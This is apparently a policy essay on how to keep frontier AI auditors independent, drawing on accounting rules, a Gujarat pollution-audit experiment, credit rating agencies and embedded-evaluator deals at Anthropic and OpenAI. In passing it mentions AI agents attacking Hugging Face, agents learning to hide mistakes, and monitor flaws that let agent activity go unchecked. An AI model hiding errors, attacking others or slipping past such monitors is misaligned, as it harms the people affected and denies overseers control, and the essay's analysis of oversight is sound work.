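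Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, used fee data from 1995 to 2000 to compare companies that had to correct their published accounts with similar companies that didn't. They found no significant link between corrections and fees for systems design or internal auditing, two services that Congress had just banned auditors from selling to companies they audit. They did find some link between corrections and fees for unspecified services. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned something useful about the company from the tax work.

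These studies can all be right because they measured different things. Abnormal accruals can reveal slight bias, but they are a rough estimate, and growing companies may have unusual accruals and buy a lot of consulting for reasons unrelated to bias. A going-concern opinion is clearly the auditor's own decision, but it is also the one most likely to lead to a lawsuit if it is wrong, so an auditor might be honest there and lenient elsewhere. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* suggests that some studies may have found nothing because their measures weren't sensitive enough.

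Counting corrections also misses errors that nobody finds, and a firm that audits an accounting system it designed may be the least likely to notice mistakes in it. The result from Kinney and colleagues is still the best evidence against banning systems work, but it can't rule out undetected errors.

Later research examined the fees auditors hoped to earn, rather than those they had already earned. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014), in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, studied clients that bought few other services one year and more the next. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, audits of these clients were worse in the first year, when the auditor still had the extra sales to win. The effect was especially large at companies with strong reasons to adjust their profits. A cap on fees for other services wouldn't catch this, because the audits suffered while those fees were still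 low.

Selling other services may also distract a firm from its audits. In *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality*, Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021) compared audit offices by how much they emphasised other services overall. Roddel (2020), writing about the research for the University of Notre Dame, reports that audit quality suffers in some cases when offices emphasise other services. The link held even for clients that bought almost nothing except the audit, so auditors' desire to protect other fees from the same client can't fully explain it. By contrast, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that auditors who also sold a client other services put less effort into the audit, but found no evidence of lower quality. They concluded that the firms had become more efficient by learning about the client.

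For frontier AI, this evidence supports restricting future sales more strongly than it supports banning every kind of extra work. It may also understate the danger, because DeFond and colleagues thought the risk of lawsuits helped keep accountants honest, and few people who rely on an AI evaluator's report could sue over it.

### Sorting the services that AI evaluators sell

The SEC's test for systems design is whether the auditor will have to judge the result, and it also works for most AI services. The table applies this test, along with a separate judgment on fees, to each service an auditor might sell to a developer it audits.

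| Service | Self-review | Fee pressure | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming before release | Low if the auditor only reports flaws; high if it designs the fixes | Moderate, and higher under a separate contract | Allow as part of the audit |
| Building tests the developer trains against | High | Moderate | Ban while the developer uses the tests or models trained on them |
| Selling training environments or data | High | High, since orders can repeat with every model | Ban |
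| Advising on a safety framework | High for drafting; low for public comments | Usually low | Ban drafting; allow published comments |
| Selling monitoring or guardrail software | High | High, since the developer pays for as long as it uses the software | Ban |

Of the services an auditor might sell, **red-teaming** most plausibly belongs in the audit itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) counts it as a way to check a developer's safety claims with different methods. Whether it creates a conflict of interest depends more on how the developer pays for it than on the work itself. If the audit contract includes red-teaming at a fixed price, the auditor gains nothing by being lenient, but if the developer orders it separately before each release, an auditor who finds too many problems may not be hired for the next one.

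**Tests that the developer trains against** stop being reliable evidence, just as tests with leaked questions do. An auditor who wrote such a test has to decide whether its results still mean anything, and the developer, her customer, wants her to say they do. If the developer uses the questions only for testing, the auditor is still reviewing her own work, but an outside specialist can check the test.

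**Training environments and data** pose the same problem on a larger scale. An environment might be a simulated office where an agent practises handling email and software scores each attempt. If the scoring rewards an agent for hiding its mistakes, the agent may learn to hide them. The firm that sold the environment would later have to report this as a fault in the model. The firm might also reuse ideas from the environment in its audit, so that the model passes because the test resembles its training. The sales could easily be worth more than the audit, and an auditor who hopes to win them is in much the same position as the accountants Causholli and colleagues studied.

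The ban should therefore also cover the periods before and after an audit. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly bars auditors of large online platforms from providing those platforms with related services for 12 months before and after the audit.

**Advising on a safety framework** is like designing a client's internal controls. A framework is the developer's policy on which dangers to test for and what it must do when a model crosses a capability threshold. An auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. An auditor who chose the thresholds can still check compliance fairly well but is badly placed to judge whether the framework is good enough. Commenting on a public draft is much less of a problem, because other people can read the comments and the developer alone decides what to adopt.

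**Monitoring and guardrail software** is the easiest case to judge. These products track what a developer's agents do or block dangerous requests, so a serious audit has to test whether they work. An auditor that sells the product could lose this customer and several others if it reports a bad result. Giving the software away removes most of the financial pressure, but the auditor would still be reviewing its own product, so someone else should test it.

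A ban on monitoring software needs an exception for software that only collects evidence for the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include continuous automated monitoring, so that an audit's conclusion lapses when the system changes too much. An auditor may need to run its own software on the developer's systems to do this. If the developer starts relying on that software to stop dangerous behaviour, it has become a safeguard, and another firm has to audit it.

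### Finding flaws and fixing them

When a tester finds a way round a developer's safeguards, the developer will often ask how to fix it, and refusing to answer could leave the public less safe. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to make recommendations. It says that reviews of a developer's test methods are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design, and that reviewers may suggest new scenarios or better scoring. An auditor who does this well helps design the tests under review.

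Auditors in other fields give advice too. Accountants write management letters, which point out weaknesses noticed during the audit and often suggest improvements. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an auditor may identify opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions. An AI auditor following the ISO rule could tell a developer that its filter misses requests in Welsh and give examples, but could not recommend how to retrain the filter.

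That line is sensible but hard to keep to in AI, because a precise description of a flaw can come close to giving the solution. A tester who reports that a monitor reads only the first 2,000 words of an agent's work has in effect told the developer to make it read the rest. This is acceptable, because the tester has a stake in the fix only if she designs it or the developer pays her extra for it.

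In a hypothetical audit, an auditor tries 200 ways of getting a model to help with a cyberattack, and 30 succeed. The auditor suggests a new filter, which the developer installs. When the auditor repeats the same 200 attempts, only two succeed, a drop from 15% to 1%. A different team then writes 200 new attempts, and 20 succeed, or 10%. The filter did help, but readers of a report by the auditor alone would have concluded that only 1% of attacks still worked. The auditor might not have been biased, since it could have believed in its own filter and seen no need for new attacks.

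A strict ban on advice would avoid this, but auditors' knowledge would soon be out of date, because testers learn a lot from seeing which fixes work and methods of attack change with each generation of models. If auditors could only write reports, the best testers might prefer to work for the developers. Some evaluators would also lose income they need to stay in business.

The defence programme's solution is to let people do both jobs for different clients. An evaluator could keep its skills current by helping Developer B repair its safeguards while it audits Developer A. This works if the evaluator can keep each developer's secrets and if the repair work doesn't crowd out the audits, the risk described in the research on distraction. Because there are so few developers, this gets harder as the evaluator works for more of them.

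When the same firm has to do both for one developer, a few conditions would make the arrangement acceptable:

- The auditor reports every serious flaw as it first found it, including those the developer has since fixed. Dangerous details can stay confidential.
- The developer's staff design and build the fix.
- People who had no part in the advice test the fix with new attacks.
- The audit fee covers any advice, so that nobody earns more by finding flaws that need a lot of repair.

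American accounting law has a small exception that suits unplanned advice. An audit firm may provide a non-audit service without advance approval if nobody recognised it as one when the engagement began and all such services come to no more than 5% of what the client pays the firm that year. The audit committee must hear about them promptly and approve them before the audit ends. If a developer pays its auditor $600,000 a year, the limit is $30,000, which would cover a few days of unplanned help with a broken safeguard but not rebuilding it.

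The developer also has to be honest about which service it bought. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outsider Oversight* that a company can distort a hired consultant's work if it controls publication, and cite the conflicted reporting on a consultant's audit of the hiring-software company HireVue. A frontier developer could likewise pay an evaluator for private advice and later tell the public that independent experts had audited its model. The contract should specify which kind of work it covers and let the evaluator publicly correct the developer if it claims the work was more than that.

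## Can an auditor be independent if the developer chooses and pays it?

A developer that dislikes an auditor's report can hire a different auditor next time, even if the first one has sold its shares in the developer, disclosed its ties and provided no other services. Critics object that the safeguards described so far remove the smaller conflicts but not this one. A ban on contingent fees doesn't help much, because the developer can pay the full fee for a harsh report and still replace the auditor with a more lenient one. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of the year on other ways of paying auditors. With a few weeks left, the companies that signed the White House Accord can still choose their own auditors.

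The best evidence on this objection comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, but the scheme had several safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

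Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported for 24,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

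- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

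Late in the second year, the engineers also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, where the auditors didn't expect to be checked. Those auditors had reported 93% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
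| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though the auditors' readings still clustered suspiciously below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

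About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. When the researchers capped a few extremely high readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator rarely closes a plant or cuts off its power for a small violation, but usually does so, or threatens to, when a reading is more than ten times the limit. Honest audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was willing to act on them. Similar rules might make AI audits more truthful without making any model safer if the audits' findings have no consequences.

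### What the experiment can and can't credit

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor, or the payment, away from the plants. It therefore doesn't prove that companies shouldn't pay their own auditors.

There is weaker evidence for two parts of the package, accuracy pay and checks on auditors' work. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old rules, while actual pollution was probably falling. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they now expected checks there too. The researchers didn't randomise either comparison, and they have no separate evidence on assignment or the central pool.

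They argue that the parts of the reform work only together. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business no matter who paid the fee. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, an assigned auditor would still skip them. And without checks, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. A common fund for AI audits that left out the checks would be a different, untested reform.

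Some checks would carry over to AI audits. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model and compare the results. It couldn't do this for the auditor's opinion that a developer's safety framework is good enough, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. Paying auditors for accurate test results has the same limit, and might lead them to neglect the parts of the audit that nobody can score.

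The Gujarat results don't justify expecting an 80% improvement in AI auditing, because many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have invented their readings, and nobody has shown that frontier AI evaluators do the same. The failure of Gujarat's old rules is more relevant to AI. The state already had certification, rotation and a penalty for lying, and auditors still lied for the plants that hired them.

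### The rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this change to test whether who pays affects the ratings. Between 1970 and 1974, Moody's tended to rate the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

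Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade them. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

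The credit rating agencies were wrong partly because their models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, a mistake that an agency paid by investors could also have made. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest payment mattered too. In one, an agency's team for monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than its team for new business. The other compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by borrowers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

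Scholl expects government-licensed AI auditors to end up like the rating agencies, which also had government approval and whose penalties came years later and were too small to threaten them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that the main American proposals for licensed AI auditors would typically let developers select and pay them.

Defenders of the present arrangement can fairly answer that an auditor known to be lenient is little use to a developer, because nobody will believe its reports. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation should matter more in a market with few auditors, but they add that recent American history suggests it isn't enough. The three agencies that dominated the credit ratings business had reputations to protect and still gave inflated ratings.

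The argument also implies a drawback to training more AI auditors, which nearly everyone in the field wants. If ten organisations can do the work rather than only two, a developer that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can shop around for another auditor.

In 2008, the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general that banks would pay them upfront. AI developers could easily copy this by paying the whole fee before an audit starts. If the audit were also listed in a conflict register, the developer couldn't quietly drop it if it was going badly.

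### How much income from one client is too much?

If the developer pays the auditor, a rule can at least limit how much of the auditor's income comes from any one developer. In accounting, the limit is usually 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Under the international ethics code, a firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed client for two years running must consider having an outside accountant review the audit. After five years, it normally has to give up the client. Britain is stricter and doesn't let a firm audit a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of the firm's income.

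Frontier AI has too few developers for an auditor to easily limit how much of its income comes from any one client. If all clients pay the same, an auditor needs at least seven to keep each one's share under 15%. A 10% limit would require at least ten. The White House Accord has six signatories, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. An auditor that worked for the other five on equal terms would get 20% of its income from each. Adding Microsoft and Amazon would lower each share to 14.3%, but only if the auditor worked for all seven companies.

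The auditor could also find other income. In a hypothetical case, it charges five developers $600,000 each, for a total of $3 million. To meet the 15% limit, it needs a total income of $4 million, including $1 million from elsewhere. To meet the 10% limit, it needs $6 million, half of it from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues note that auditing smaller AI companies or doing non-audit work would help. Too much non-audit work could distract the auditor from its audits, as seems to happen at some accounting firms.

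They also suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, without naming one. At 25%, an auditor could get all its income from four equal clients. The objection is that a higher limit would let more auditors comply without making any of them more independent. The limit exists because auditors fear losing a big client, and a shortage of clients makes that fear worse. An evaluator with 40 staff that lost a quarter of its income might have to dismiss ten of them.

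It would be better to keep the 15% limit but change what happens when an auditor exceeds it. The auditor could continue if another organisation reviewed its work before publication and the conflict register showed the developer's share of its income. The accountants' code takes a similar approach in the first few years.

A limit on the share of a firm's total income that comes from one client can miss conflicts of interest at large firms. Enron's $52 million in fees for 2000 came to less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would have easily met such a limit, but Enron was very important to its Houston office and the partner in charge. Accenture, with revenue of about $70 billion a year, could earn hundreds of millions of dollars from Anthropic and stay under 1%. A rule for AI should therefore also apply the limit to the business unit that does the audit, in this case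 Faculty. It should also prevent the lead auditor's pay from depending on whether the client stays.

### Access as payment

An auditor that charges nothing still depends on the developer for access. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment for the investigation but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information.

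METR also discloses in a footnote that its investigators knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected their judgment calls on drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who worries about losing future invitations has much the same reason to be gentle as one who worries about losing future fees. Even so, the report is unflattering to OpenAI, since it describes about 700 agents joining the attack.

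METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR says its need for strong working relationships still shaped the project. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".

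Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is good practice, whoever it concerns. To judge METR's independence, readers would need to know whether it would have been as quick to drop an equally weak claim in a company's favour, and they have no way to find out.

METR's offer to let any company leave silently is more worrying. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. If companies with bad results used this option, the published report would make the industry look safer than it is. There is no sign that any company did, but a silent withdrawal would not leave one.

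California legislator Bauer-Kahan has heard the same worry about losing access from other evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny them future access. Evaluators who refuse a developer's money therefore still face much of the pressure, though none of this shows that any evaluator has changed a conclusion.

The plants in Gujarat had no such power over their new auditors. Each plant had to accept the auditor it was assigned, and the state could shut it down and disconnect its water and electricity if it filed no audit. Paying AI auditors from a pool would copy only part of this arrangement. To copy the rest, a developer would have to commit in advance to several audits on fixed terms of access. If the developer withdrew from an audit, the auditor should be free to announce it.

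### Who funds the evaluators now

METR is funded mainly by donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates* page. The free model access for the OpenAI investigation was worth less than 1% of that. METR lists the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

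An evaluator that turns down developers' money has to raise a lot of money elsewhere. In a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, given what AI companies were offering. At the time, METR was open to donations from developers' employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. It has since stopped accepting them.

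AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, has set a different limit on whose money it takes. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million and had accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Its other donors included Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems and would benefit if audits became common.

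Other evaluators are businesses. Apollo Research charges its clients a market price. Vals AI, which tests and ranks models, has raised venture capital. Venture investors expect fast growth, and an evaluator would struggle to grow fast if it annoyed the few developers that might become its largest customers. Some venture funds also own shares in AI developers. An evaluator should at least disclose which of its investors do.

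### Do donors bring the conflict back?

Donors can also compromise an auditor's independence, although they usually have less influence than clients. A foundation doesn't choose which developer its grantee audits, and it seldom sees a report before publication. A donor with a small part of their wealth in a developer would also lose little from an unfavorable audit, but a donor with most of their fortune in one developer could lose a lot. An evaluator that hopes for another gift from such a donor may guess what they would like to read.

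Donations from people with a financial stake in AI developers will probably matter more from now on. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and its November listing means many other shareholders will soon be able to sell shares and donate the proceeds. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees doesn't mention former employees. On its funding page, METR thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. Nobody has shown that their support influenced METR's work, and it isn't public whether they profit from the firm's stake.

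Replacing developers' fees with donations could remove an evaluator's incentive to be lenient but give it one to exaggerate risk. Donors who fear AI will want to hear that the evaluator has found something, and an evaluator that keeps reporting low risk may find it harder to raise more money. Trump administration officials suspect this kind of bias.

The fee-dependence limit would also work for donors, who are easier to find than frontier developers. A 15% limit on METR's $71 million would cap each donor's commitment at about $10.7 million. METR may already meet that limit, but outsiders can't check without knowing how much each donor committed. Multi-year gifts that donors can't take back after an unwelcome report would also help.

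### Other ways to choose and pay

Under a system of **pooled fees**, developers would still pay for audits but would not choose their auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the assessors. A developer that spends $100 billion would contribute $50 million, enough for more than 80 audits at $600,000 each. The policy researcher Caroline Siegel-Singh wants governments to pay in as well, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooling.

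The main weakness of the fund is that the developers paying into it might control it together, instead of each controlling its own auditor. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start the fund. If contributions were voluntary, a developer could also stop paying after a harsh report. The PCAOB avoids this problem because the law requires listed companies to pay its fee. Without such a law, developers could pay several years in advance, before they knew what the auditors would find.

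**Assignment by a regulator** has the best evidence, since it was part of the reform in Gujarat. An assigned auditor gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. But Gujarat had 34 to 42 active audit firms, and frontier AI has a handful. If four organisations can audit a developer and two have conflicts, the regulator can choose only between the other two. Repeatedly reassigning auditors would also waste expertise, because an auditor needs months to understand how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such fields.

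Scholl argues that random assignment also removes the competition that is supposed to make private auditors invent better tests, because a good auditor wins no more work than a mediocre one. A regulator could give more audits to firms whose results hold up when someone repeats them, but it would need staff who can judge whether they do. Assigning auditors is also politically difficult. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but Congress turned the plan into a study, and the SEC never set up the board.

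**Insurers** could hire the auditors, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Koivula and Tlaie give an early example from Germany, where local businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the first of the TÜV inspection companies. AI Frontiers argues that liability insurance should be compulsory for AI developers. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would have to pay claims for risks it underestimated.

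Having insurers pay for audits works least well for the worst disasters. If a policy covers losses up to $1 billion, a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident costs the insurer $10 million on average, and so does a 1% chance of a $100 billion accident. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to pay an auditor to tell the two apart. Serious accidents may also be so rare that a careless insurer makes money for years, as the rating agencies did. Insurance works better for frequent, moderate harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's data.

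**Public auditors** need neither fees nor donations, and a law could give them a right of entry that no private evaluator has. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build a capable team. Brundage and colleagues put its staff at more than 100 technical people and its funding at £66 million a year, well ahead of its American counterpart. But governments publish little about their tests and struggle to match developers' salaries. They also want their own country's developers to win, so a minister who has promised an AI boom may not welcome a report that would delay a national champion's next model.

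A public institute could be useful without auditing every developer. It could repeat a random sample of private auditors' tests unannounced, as the engineers did in Gujarat. This would take far fewer people than full audits, and a private auditor who softened a result would know that someone with no stake in the contract might repeat the test a week later.

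## What changes when auditors work inside the company?

A second team that repeats an auditor's tests can catch a softened result, but it learns nothing about systems the developer showed to neither team. An embedded evaluator is more likely to notice what is missing because she works inside the developer for an extended time, with access close to that of its staff. But she also socializes with the people she assesses, and she works on a laptop they can take back.

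### The September pledges

In his essay of September 12, Amodei promised an outside team ongoing access to Anthropic, with desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact sensitive information but could not remove findings merely because it disliked them. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the evaluators would observe models during training and talk to employees, partly to check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Altman made a similar but less detailed promise for OpenAI.

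In a March 2026 pilot, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. Changing a single setting made the monitors misclassify an agent's activity and skip it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR thought this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Without inside access, an auditor testing the finished model would almost certainly have missed it.

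OpenAI ran a pilot on tighter terms from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher, and OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose where it had, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed the flaws in its live safeguards, but they haven't verified this, which an evaluator still on site could have done.

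### What the companies have agreed since

Anthropic and OpenAI both at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic became more flexible during the talks and now sorts evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-level access, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

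METR's six researchers can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

OpenAI announced its four agreements on November 16. The publication terms vary a lot between evaluators:

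| Evaluator and host | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and practices | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months on whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
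| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitors and debugs training runs | Will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

METR has an agreement with OpenAI too. It will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR proposed.

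None of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out, and the assessors can't read the company's internal chat. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Under the terms Apollo announced, OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because providing it isn't technically feasible.

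OpenAI presents this as a first phase and says the assessors helped design the rules. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* reports that OpenAI also told NPR the assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Even so, these are specialist reviews of topics OpenAI agreed to, not the employee-level access Altman promised.

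Financial ties complicate some of the arrangements. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while METR planned to use its own funds. Accenture has also announced that about 30,000 of its professionals will train on Anthropic's Claude models and that the two companies will develop products together. Goodfire will help debug the training it assesses, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have rejected the idea, which is evidence of its independence, but debugging is still a service to the developer, so someone else should audit the result.

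### A colleague's access, without a colleague's ties

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues published the fullest proposal for embedding evaluators in companies. They want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. This access covers the systems themselves, the people who run them, and documents such as incident reports. An evaluator can then compare what a policy requires with what an engineer says happens and with the logs. A developer that refuses a request should have to give its reasons.

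Evaluators would start with three subjects: how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. They would be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Serious or unresolved problems would go to a named senior employee, then to the board and, in exceptional cases, eventually to a government body.

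Their minimum conditions for independence ban significant commercial ties and payment that depends on the findings. Researchers called for both bans in their September letter. The conditions also require evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and manage their conflicts of interest. Going by its published terms, METR meets these conditions at Anthropic fairly well, apart from gaps in its disclosures about personal ties. SecureBio lacks editorial control as long as Anthropic has to approve publication. Accenture has the kind of commercial tie that the conditions rule out.

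Charnock and colleagues find a drawback in every safeguard. Rotating evaluators limits familiarity but loses knowledge of the developer's systems, and it requires enough evaluators to take turns. Cooling-off periods make recruitment harder. Because experts are scarce, the paper relies heavily on disclosure despite its weaknesses.

A company that decides when to invite evaluators may choose a time when it expects good results, and one that knows the date can put things in order beforehand. Having evaluators there continuously avoids both problems but brings them closest to the staff. An exit clause, which lets a developer block publication of the findings, might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let them hide the findings the public most needs. The paper discusses such a clause but doesn't recommend it, and developers that have already made public pledges shouldn't need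 that incentive.

The case for embedding auditors is based on short engagements. No evaluator has yet worked inside a frontier developer long enough to show how familiarity develops, but accounting and banking have decades of experience with it.

### Rotation in accounting

Accountants address familiarity between auditors and clients by rotating the auditors. The new auditor has no history with the client, but also doesn't know where the problems usually are.

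The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the lead partner on a US listed company's audit and the partner who reviews the work to step down after five years. SEC rules keep both away from the client for another five years. The accounting firm itself can stay indefinitely, and some American companies have had the same firm for more than a century.

The European Union's 2014 audit regulation also requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years at most. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or 24 if two firms share the work. The outgoing firm cannot audit the company again for four years. Firms must normally replace the key partners on an audit after seven years.

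In 2002, Congress considered requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but first asked its investigative arm, now called the Government Accountability Office, to study the idea. Nearly all the largest accounting firms told the office that changing firms would raise the cost of a first-year audit by more than 20%. They had an interest in keeping their clients, though a new auditor does have a lot to learn. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board revived the idea in 2011 and later dropped it after opposition in Congress.

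### Fresh eyes or lost knowledge?

There is some evidence that a new audit partner notices problems the old one missed. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied Chinese records of the corrections auditors made to companies' draft accounts. Auditors made more corrections in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the successor's first year. Outgoing partners may have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a successor finding their mistakes.

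Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) similarly found in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* that companies discovered more past errors after a new partner took over, but they found no clear change in how often companies made new ones.

A larger American study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), is less encouraging. It used confidential PCAOB data and found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner improved them. Firms seemed to try hard to prevent disruption, and the first audits under a new partner took more hours.

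Replacing the whole firm costs more. Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975, and for a long time the limit was nine years. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that incoming Italian firms worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year, and that audit quality was lower in the first three years than later.

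Accounting studies suggest rotating individual auditors but keeping the same audit organisation, though they measure errors in financial statements and so can't show how long an AI evaluator stays alert. METR's discovery in March depended on detailed knowledge of one company's infrastructure, which a new organisation would have to acquire from scratch. There may also be no other qualified organisation to take over.

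Five years is too long for an embedded evaluator, though, because an embedded evaluator may be at the company every working day, while an accountant typically spends part of each year on a client. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce didn't exist five years ago. A ten-year limit on METR's work at Anthropic would first apply in 2036.

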